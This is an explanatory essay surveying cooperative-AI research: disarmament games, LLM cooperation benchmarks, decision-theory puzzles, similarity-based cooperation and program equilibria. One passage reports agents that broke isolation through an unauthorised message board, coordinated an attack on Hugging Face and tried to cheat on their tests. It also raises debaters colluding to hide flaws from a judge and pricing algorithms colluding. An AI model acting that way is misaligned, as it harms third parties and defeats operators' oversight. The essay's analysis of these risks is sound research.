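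Moon and Conitzer also checked whether players would want to carry out the punishments, since an empty threat would not keep the group cooperating. In their experiments, players did want to, provided that the network was large enough. The results are about equilibria on random graphs, so they don't show where a real network of AI agents would lie. But they suggest that an operator could see cooperation hold up well for a long time and get little warning before it collapsed.

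### Giving up options

Some games happen only once, but the players may have time to prepare. They can, for example, give up some of their own options, as countries do when they scrap weapons. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) worked out when this helps. Two players take turns permanently removing options, and each can verify what the other has removed. When one of them stops, they play the game that remains.

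Their first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option, Painful, that hurts everybody. Both players face the same payoffs, so the table gives only one player's:

| A player's own choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects | If the other chooses Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Painful | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the start, defecting is best for both players, and each would get 1. The first player then gives up Defect. If the second player defected, the first player's best reply would be Painful, and each would get only 0.5. So the second player gives up Defect as well. Cooperating is now the best choice for both, whatever the other does, and each gets 3. The plan fails without Painful, because a player who gave up Defect in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma could only cooperate, even if the other player defected.

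Deng and Conitzer turn this into a general test. A sequence of steps can be part of an equilibrium only if the player whose turn it is can never guarantee itself more by stopping than it would get at the end. By this test, disarmament can help in the Traveler's Dilemma. If both agents give up every option except 0 and 7, an agent that faces a 7 gets 9 by matching it and only 4 by choosing 0, so both choosing 7 becomes an equilibrium, alongside both choosing 0. The agent that moves first takes a risk, though. Once it has kept only 0 and 7, its partner could stop, keep all its options and play 6. The first agent's best reply to 6 is 7, which would give the partner 10. The partner has reason to continue disarming only if it expects the first agent to play 0 when it stops, so the agents again need to agree on which equilibrium they will play.

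In larger games, finding out whether a plan exists may be impractical. Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether disarmament can lead to a given outcome is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard but a computer can quickly check a proposed sequence of steps. The problem is NP-complete even if the players are allowed only three steps, but it is easy with two.

Players can do better if they can give up probabilities as well as whole options. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could gradually lower the maximum probability with which it may defect. If the players knew which reduction would be the last, whoever was due to make it would refuse, and so every earlier reduction would be refused too. Deng and Conitzer therefore make it random whether the reductions stop after each step. With a one-third chance of stopping, for instance, the scheme works as long as no step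 cuts a player's maximum by more than half. As the chance of stopping shrinks, both players' payoffs approach the 3 they would get from full cooperation. Deng and Conitzer prove a kind of folk theorem for this method, which covers all payoffs above what each player can secure alone and doesn't require the game to be repeated.

It is hard to see how a government could prove that it will attack with a probability of at most 12%. Conitzer and Oesterheld think the idea suits software better, because programmers could take turns committing lines of code that rule out certain probabilities. Each side would still need to be sure that the code it inspects is the code that will run.

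Later results are also mixed. Countries usually disarm by scrapping a resource, such as a missile, which removes every plan that needed it. Deng and Conitzer study this in *Disarmament Games With Resource* and again find NP-complete problems when resources must be given up whole, and a folk-theorem-like result when players can give up fractions of them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) proves that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a game has any disarmament guaranteed to leave nobody worse off, even if only one player gives anything up.

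### Tests on language models

All of this describes what ideally rational players could do. Members of the lab have since tested several remedies on large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma with four levels, a trust game and a three-player game about contributing to a public good. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. Tewolde and Conitzer thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures and a fund of the investor Jaan Tallinn for financial support, which suggests that the lab's original donor has continued to fund its work.

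In the plain games, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most games. These results are relevant to the Traveler's Dilemma argument because they indicate that current systems undercut each other when told to look after themselves, at least when the undercutting takes only a few steps.

The researchers then added one remedy at a time. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player got a new partner every round and saw that partner's record. In one version, players also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others. Under mediation, players could let a third party decide for them. They all knew its plan beforehand, and its action could depend on who else had delegated. Under contracts,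 players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates fully. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replace lower-scoring ones. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

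| Remedy | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that repetition, the fuller kind of reputation, mediation and contracts can each support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that the players are likely enough to meet again when the remedy depends on future encounters. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. Since all of these remedies have a cooperative equilibrium, the gap between 0.23 and 0.80 must have to do with how easily the models find it, which is the equilibrium selection problem again. Contracts may have an advantage because a single good proposal was often enough, and once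 everyone had accepted it, the remaining decision was simple.

The models did not always follow the theory meant to explain their cooperation. With reputation, they cooperated *less* with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Lowering the chance of further rounds made reputation work better, although it should have given the models less reason to care about their record. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best in every case but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

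The high scores in the last column come partly from weak players like this one dying out. The models did not learn during that simulation. It covers only these six models, which their makers have since replaced. Each combination of models, game and remedy ran only three times, so the totals are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. The benchmark does not include disarmament or programs that read each other's code.

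Repetition looks less helpful in longer experiments. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80. They tested seven openly available models on four games, again including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma. Models that saw no past rounds mostly defected, and seeing a few rounds made them cooperate much more. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew longer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above throughout.

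Liu and colleagues checked whether long prompts were confusing the models. When they kept the length the same but replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation, much of the cooperation came back, so the content of the history mattered more than its length. They think an occasional stray defection provokes retaliation, which stays on the record for many rounds and provokes more. If so, the models had come to play something like grim trigger, a strategy that deters deliberate cheating very well but works very badly once somebody defects by accident.

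The researchers also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not used in training. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned in part simply to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

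### When cooperation harms others

The payoffs in these games leave out everyone who isn't playing, so cooperation that benefits the players can harm other people. Suppose the two players are shops, "cooperate" means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting. The grim trigger strategy that sustained cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is now a price-fixing scheme, and the table leaves out the customers who pay the higher prices. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge in a footnote that people generally want firms to compete on price, and that collusion between pricing algorithms may need to be addressed. They add that some proposals for making AI safe also rely on competition between AI systems. One of the works they cite is about debate, in which two systems argue against each other so that a human judge can find the flaws in both cases, which the debaters could agree to hide if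 they cooperated.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how they did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used the board, and some 700 of them eventually joined the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents gave up their chances of success to help the group. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on one of the models involved to search the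 records, and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

The incident supports part of the lab's argument, since someone studying a single isolated agent could hardly have predicted what hundreds of them would do with a message board. But it is not an example of well-aligned agents trapped by bad incentives, because the agents were trying to cheat on their tests. They also had no visible trouble cooperating. More skill at cooperation would have made things worse for Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed a reliable way to keep its agents apart.

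The agenda's reply to the whole objection is that researchers can ask many of the same questions in order to *prevent* cooperation. Knowing when learning programs will start to cooperate also helps predict when pricing programs will start to collude. This reply works well for prediction but less well for the tools that the research produces, because colluders can also use a method that helps two agents trust each other. Tewolde and colleagues name collusion as a risk of their work and recommend using the work cautiously.

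Their results also suggest that some of this cooperation will be hard to prevent. A regulator could forbid competing sellers from using the same mediator or signing contracts that reward high prices. But repeated interaction led to nearly full cooperation without either, once the better-scoring models had spread, and pricing programs that compete in the same market every day already interact repeatedly.

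## Cooperation between copies and near-copies

Pricing programs that reason in the same way might keep prices high even if they interacted only once. Each could infer that if it undercuts, the other is probably undercutting too. In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called people who think like this "superrational". He argued that players who know they are all equally rational should expect to reach the same answer, so they should cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

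Writers on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, later asked the same question about programs, which can be exact copies of each other. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes the problem as what to do when the world contains several "approximately you-shaped pieces". They mention the idea that an agent should treat an exact copy's choices as fully under its own control. It is less clear how an agent should treat a near-copy, such as a program that shares most of the agent's code but has a different owner.

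### When a near-copy is similar enough

Let p be the probability that the other player's act matches one's own, whichever act that is. As before, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which treats one's own act as evidence, values the two acts as follows:

- Cooperating: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
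- Defecting: 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p

| p | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

EDT therefore recommends cooperating when p exceeds 2/3. Someone who flips a coin matches half the time, so the other player must be considerably more like oneself than a stranger is, but need not be nearly identical. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and would rise to 0.8 if mutual cooperation yielded only 2.

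Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting at every p, including 1, because a player's choice does not affect the other's, and defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does.

The EDT calculation also depends on what the other player does when the choices don't match. If p is the probability of a match, a mismatch means the other player does the opposite. If the other player instead copies one's choice with probability b and otherwise always defects, the expected value of cooperating is 3b and that of defecting is 1, because the other player defects in either case when one defects. The threshold for cooperating then falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Telling an agent that its opponent is "50% similar" could therefore justify either choice, an ambiguity that also arises in experiments on language models.

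### A bet that costs causal decision theorists money

Causal decision theorists are not much troubled that two cooperating copies end up richer than two defecting ones. They answer, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that each copy would have gotten even more by defecting. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case that is harder to answer this way, because the agent hands over money even though it could walk away without losing anything.

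A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both people believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average. It costs $1, so he can expect to lose 25 cents, and under EDT he should buy nothing.

A follower of CDT reasons that his choice cannot change what is in the boxes. Let r₀, r₁ and r₂ be the probabilities he gives to the seller having predicted "neither", "box 1" and "box 2". Box 1 contains money unless she predicted "box 1", so the probability that it contains money is r₀ + r₂. For box 2 it is r₀ + r₁. Since r₀ + r₁ + r₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + r₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. He expects that box to hold at least $1.50 on average, a profit of at least 50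 cents, so he buys it. After paying, he takes his own purchase into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller doesn't need to be a very good predictor. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values at least one box at $1.01 or more, and the seller still makes about one cent per sale on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for 20 cents she will cancel Tuesday's offer. He knows that if he refuses, he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. On Monday, CDT treats Tuesday's choice like any other event, so it recommends paying the 20 cents. He could have kept his money by turning down both offers. A set of bets that guarantees a loss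 is called a Dutch book. CDT maximises expected utility, and some of the best-known arguments for doing so rest on avoiding Dutch books. Several people on LessWrong had independently given similar arguments to Oesterheld and Conitzer's.

The argument assumes that the buyer knows the rules and cares only about expected money. It also assumes that the seller predicts his choice better than chance and can predict the result of any random device he has. The version with the Monday offer further assumes that he cannot commit to what he will do on Tuesday.

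People are somewhat predictable even when they try not to be, which weakens a CDT defender's objection that the seller couldn't predict the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic program is perfectly predictable if the seller has its source code. Tossing a coin would help the buyer, but CDT never strictly prefers it, because by CDT's calculation a coin toss between two boxes is never worth more than the better box. The seller could also empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin.

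Another defence of CDT is that changing one's mind between Monday and Tuesday is harmless. Causal decision theorists already accept that they would pay to commit to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor examines them and would take both boxes afterwards. Similarly, if both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT would pay to commit to one-boxing before seeing the contents and would take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the change is justified in these cases because the agent loses its influence over the prediction or learns what is in the boxes, whereas nothing of that kind happens between Monday and Tuesday.

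Some defenders of CDT might prefer to repair it. One proposal is to choose only *ratifiable* options, which still look best to an agent who knows it will choose them. No option in the bet is ratifiable, because an agent who knows it will buy box 1 would rather have box 2, and one who knows it will buy nothing would rather have either box. A second proposal is to follow on Tuesday the plan one would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the certain loss but not the expected loss in the simpler bet. It can also make the choice in Newcomb's problem depend on whether the agent had a trivial decision to make, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor looked.

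A more promising repair is to give the buyer several probability distributions instead of one and have him judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box has a distribution under which it is probably empty, so he buys nothing. In his blog post *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses both the version with the Monday offer and a 2021 paper by Gallow that raises related trouble for CDT.

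Oesterheld and Conitzer call their bet "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". The objection seems very strong for predictable software, because anyone who could read such an agent's code would have a reason to offer it the bet. But it does not show that copies should cooperate. In the bet, no option is best whatever the seller predicted, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma defecting is best whatever the other player does. A causal decision theorist who adopts the repair with several distributions avoids the loss, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and, for the same reason, defects against a copy of himself.

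### What programs learn by trial and error

In these philosophical examples, the agent knows how reliable the predictor is or how closely the other player resembles it. A program usually has to learn this from experience, and how it learns can determine its behaviour before anyone chooses a decision theory for it. Many programs learn by reinforcement. They keep a running estimate of each action's reward, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others.

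An early test seemed to favour cooperation. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen ran unmodified learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that the algorithms reached the solution that maximises expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem usually means taking one box.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) reach a less encouraging result for a different kind of predictor, one that knows the learner's policy (the probability with which it takes each action) but not what it will do on a particular occasion. They think this is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose at random while anyone who has its code can see the probabilities. Their example is a self-driving car. When other drivers don't know how it drives,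 careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time. Once they learn that cars of this type never take risks, they start to cut them off.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that takes one box with probability x earns 10x on average when it takes one box and 10x + 5 when it takes both. Taking both therefore pays 5 more at any given x. But the learner's average reward over both actions is 5 + 5x, so it does best by always taking one box, which earns it 10, compared with 5 for always taking both.

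Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this type keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. In this problem, that means always taking both boxes. When the learner tries an action at random, the predictor has already responded to its usual behaviour, so the learner sees only the extra 5 from the second box. It then takes both boxes more often, the predictor adjusts, and the learner ends up with half of what it could have received.

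The result applies directly to copies. If a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent that follows the same policy, its policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such policy is to defect. The copies have the same probability of cooperating but randomize independently, so a learner that tries cooperating usually faces a copy that defects, and it learns that cooperating earns a lower reward than defecting.

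The learners don't always settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts a traveller will choose, so the traveller's best policy is to pick each city with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes the action it rates highest can never settle on that policy. Learners that stop trying alternatives can settle on a wider range of policies. For example, they could keep taking one box forever because they never find out that a second box would add 5.

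The two studies need not conflict. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the actual choice with fixed accuracy, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, in which taking one box is correlated with finding the million. The answer for copies therefore depends partly on whether they are engineered so that their random choices coincide. Researchers are still trying other learning methods on Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that CDT and EDT both fail to capture the problem's causal structure.

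### Learning which promises to believe

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) start by asking what a learner *should* do. The usual theory of rational choice assumes that an agent knows every logical and mathematical truth. No real agent does, and the assumption leads to contradictions in problems that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and another pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all these truths would know its own choice, and so would always prefer the other option.

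Their agent faces a long series of decisions. In each round it picks an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
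2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Betting on the digits of π shows how the conditions work together. In each round the agent can take a fixed sum or a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π, which the agent cannot compute, is 1. One hypothesis recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly that amount. Because this promise is always met, the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimates must eventually be at least that high. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than one half. If the digits look random to the agent, this promise is also met on average. The agent's estimates must therefore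 eventually reach the larger of the two amounts, and because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much. To do so, it has to bet when the fixed sum is below one half and take the sum when it is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents can exist by constructing one that holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The winning hypothesis decides the agent's choice, pays the reward it promised from its "wealth", and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth, but small regular allowances let each eventually be tried again. The agent needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it evaluates.

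These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A hypothesis that recommends one box and predicts the million is accurate, while one that recommends both boxes and predicts more overestimates the reward. In the self-referring problem, the agents learn to take the certain 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose what EDT recommends in such problems, although the agents do not calculate EDT's conditional probabilities. They add that, as far as they know, philosophers have never given a formal account of where those probabilities should come from.

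This is consistent with the result about ordinary reinforcement learners. The proof that the agent will one-box assumes that taking one box is rewarded whenever the agent does it. That assumption fails if the predictor knows only the probability that the agent will take one box.

The theory narrows down behavior much less when two of these agents play each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this includes mutual cooperation, even though each agent cares only about the current round. Many standard learning rules necessarily end in defection. The criterion allows cooperation because an agent judges a hypothesis only by the rewards the agent actually got in the tests. If the other agent happens to defect whenever the first one tests "defect,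 and get 4", the first agent gets 1 and the hypothesis loses credibility. But the criterion doesn't ensure that the other agent defects during these tests, and pairs of agents may also end up in much worse patterns. All of these guarantees hold only in the long run, so a designer can't use them to predict an agent's first thousand decisions.

### Agents that see only how alike they are

A designer who wants agents to cooperate can make their cooperation depend on similarity from the start. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Conitzer and others, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, studies games in which two people, called principals, each submit a policy to play for them. Each policy chooses an action after seeing a single number that measures how much the two policies differ, possibly with some random error. A mediator could supply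 the number, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

Moving the decision to the principals avoids the dispute between EDT and CDT. A principal's choice of policy causally affects the number that the other side's policy receives, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to submit a policy that cooperates with similar policies.

The simplest policies have a threshold. They cooperate if the number they see is at or below the threshold, and defect otherwise. Suppose that the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy, and that the payoffs are the ones used above. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate and each principal gets 3. Now one of them lowers her threshold to 0.9:

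- The gap is now 0.1, so each policy sees 0.1 plus the error.
- Her policy cooperates if the error is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time. Each defection gains her 1 point, or 0.2 on average.
- The other policy cooperates if the error is at most 0.9, so it defects 10% of the time. Each of those defections costs her 3 points, or 0.3 on average.

She ends up with 2.9 instead of 3, so both principals choosing 1 is an equilibrium. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, as is any pair of thresholds at or below 0, which makes the policies defect even against exact copies.

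The main theorem characterizes the outcomes that such signals make possible. A combination of strategies can result from an equilibrium, for some way of measuring difference, exactly when each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. A single number therefore allows the same cooperative outcomes as reading each other's full source code. The proof, however, uses a measure designed for the outcome in question. It returns "no difference" if both principals submitted the prescribed policies and "different" otherwise, and the policies punish any difference. Two policies that count as similar under such a measure can behave differently. For example, one can always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time.

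A second theorem rules out lopsided results like that under more natural assumptions. The game must be symmetric, and each player's action must add a fixed amount to each payoff regardless of what the other player does, as in this Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure must treat the players alike, show the least difference between exact copies, and give little information about policies that are very different. If no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off, then an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Otherwise, the principal who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. This makes it easier to agree on an equilibrium than in repeated games, where patient players can sustain almost any division of the payoffs.

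The researchers then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They made the Prisoner's Dilemma harder by replacing its two actions with complicated functions. A network's payoff depended on how close its own function was to a "defect" function and how close its opponent's was to a "cooperate" function. Each network received −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. The researchers trained the two networks in turn, each to do better against the other's current policy.

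From a random start, this failed in all 26 runs, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar policies is worthwhile only if the opponent already does it, so neither network would benefit from going first. The researchers therefore first trained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated policies. After this training, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04.

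The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation in the second. They had trained only against copies and random policies, which may not prepare them for an opponent trained to look similar and then defect. The experiment shows that this kind of cooperation can survive some self-interested learning, but the researchers first had to train the networks to cooperate.

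### What language models do with a similarity score

Today's language models learned from large amounts of human writing, including arguments about Newcomb's problem, though nobody trained them for this game. Oesterheld and others compiled a set of Newcomb-like questions to find out which decision theory the models favour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work was the first to show that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to EDT, and that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

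A model's answers about a puzzle may not predict what it does in a game. Kundu and colleagues, who include Conitzer and two other members of the lab, therefore had nine models play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and asked for ten decisions at each level.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, the models behaved as in the lab's earlier tests, and all but GPT-4o almost always defected. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. These six were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and a Qwen model, and they reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of its decisions, then less as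 the score rose, until it stopped altogether. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models' written reasoning mostly fits these choices. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning usually described the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, which is the causal argument, and the model defected even at a score of 100%. Other models interpreted the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. A second language model searched the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent, so the models seem to have cooperated to increase their own payoffs. However, written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what produces a model's choice.

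The point at which the models switched to cooperating also makes sense. The thresholds and averages that Kundu and colleagues report fit payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. With these payoffs, a model should cooperate above 50% if it expects a dissimilar opponent to defect regardless, and above 75% if it expects that opponent to make the opposite choice to its own. In steps of 10, the models would start cooperating at 60% and 80%. The first assumption was more common in the models' reasoning.

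Kundu and colleagues formalize this way of thinking as a "similarity equilibrium", in which no player expects to gain by changing strategy if it assumes that each other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise stay put. At b = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players must choose whatever is best for all of them if they all do the same. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only symmetric similarity equilibrium once b exceeds one half. They offer the definition as a description of how models behave, and acknowledge that a causal decision theorist would still defect at any b. The definition fits less well in a public goods game with more than two players, where it also requires b to exceed only one half for cooperation, but the models found it much harder to cooperate.

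More worryingly, the source of the score made little difference to the models' choices. The researchers told them that it was based on one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas and personality questions to random coin tosses. A score based on coin tosses doesn't help predict how the other player will act, so under EDT it is no reason to cooperate. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised this, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

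Kundu and colleagues also used two methods to compute real similarity scores for five models, and let the models play each other. In one method, they counted how often two models gave the same answers. In the other, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged how similar they were. The table gives the resulting payoffs, again on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

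| Test used to measure similarity | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Personality traits | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Newcomb-like questions | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The best of these results are close to those for mediation and contracts in the lab's earlier study of remedies, though the two studies used different models and Kundu and colleagues call the comparison rough. On the exam questions, the models' answers differed so much that the matching score led almost all of them to defect. When the models judged similarity themselves, they considered each other very similar and mostly cooperated. Reading another model's explanations seems to have made that model look similar even when its answers were different.

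A model that cooperates based on a score it has not checked is easy to exploit. Anyone who can forge a high score can defect against it and get the highest payoff in the game, leaving it with nothing. Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that the agents cannot verify.

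## Agents that read or simulate each other's code

An agent doesn't need a forgeable similarity score if it can read its opponent's program. Conitzer and Oesterheld introduce this possibility with the two charitable funds that face a Prisoner's Dilemma when choosing between the climate and their own towns. Each gets 30,000 units of what it values if both clean up their own towns, and 40,000 if both give to the climate. Both would gain if each could make its donation depend on the other's.

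Suppose that AI systems manage the funds and that their code is public, perhaps because donors demand it or because the funds hope outsiders will find bugs. It isn't obvious how each program should use the other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Even a program that predicted its opponent perfectly and chose the best reply would defect, because defecting is the best reply whatever the opponent does.

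Game theorists avoid this problem by analyzing the choices of the people who write the programs. In a program game, each person submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses an action. Submitting a program counts as a move, so the usual definition of equilibrium applies. Two programs form a "program equilibrium" if neither person could do better by submitting a different one.

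### Cooperating with an identical program

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can access its own text through a standard programming technique called quining. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, two people who both submit this program get 3 each. Anyone who submits a different program against it faces defection and gets at most 1.

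Economists and game theorists found this equilibrium well before AI safety researchers took it up. In the 1980s Ken Binmore imagined players exchanging their code before a game, although he considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described the program that cooperates with its own copy, and Ariel Rubinstein included the idea in a 1998 book. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium and proved a folk theorem for it. In a single round, programs that compare texts can sustain much the same range of payoffs as patient players can in a repeated game.

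For this to work, both people must submit exactly the same text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. The two funds' programs would almost inevitably differ, since each would have code about its own causes. A programmer could add a list of approved partners in advance, but the program still couldn't recognise a willing partner that wasn't on the list.

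### Cooperating because of a proof

Contributors to LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with advanced AI that held a workshop on the problem, developed a less fragile equilibrium. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) starts from a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. If the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

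What happens when two FairBots meet is harder to see. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, since each could then find its proof, but so does mutual defection, since neither would then have anything to find. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they always cooperate. His argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic about formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove the conditional "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. The argument works even if the two FairBots have different code:

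1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, and the reverse also holds. Both facts follow from the code, so the system can prove them.
2. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, then so is each half of it. Each program then finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate. The system can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
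3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

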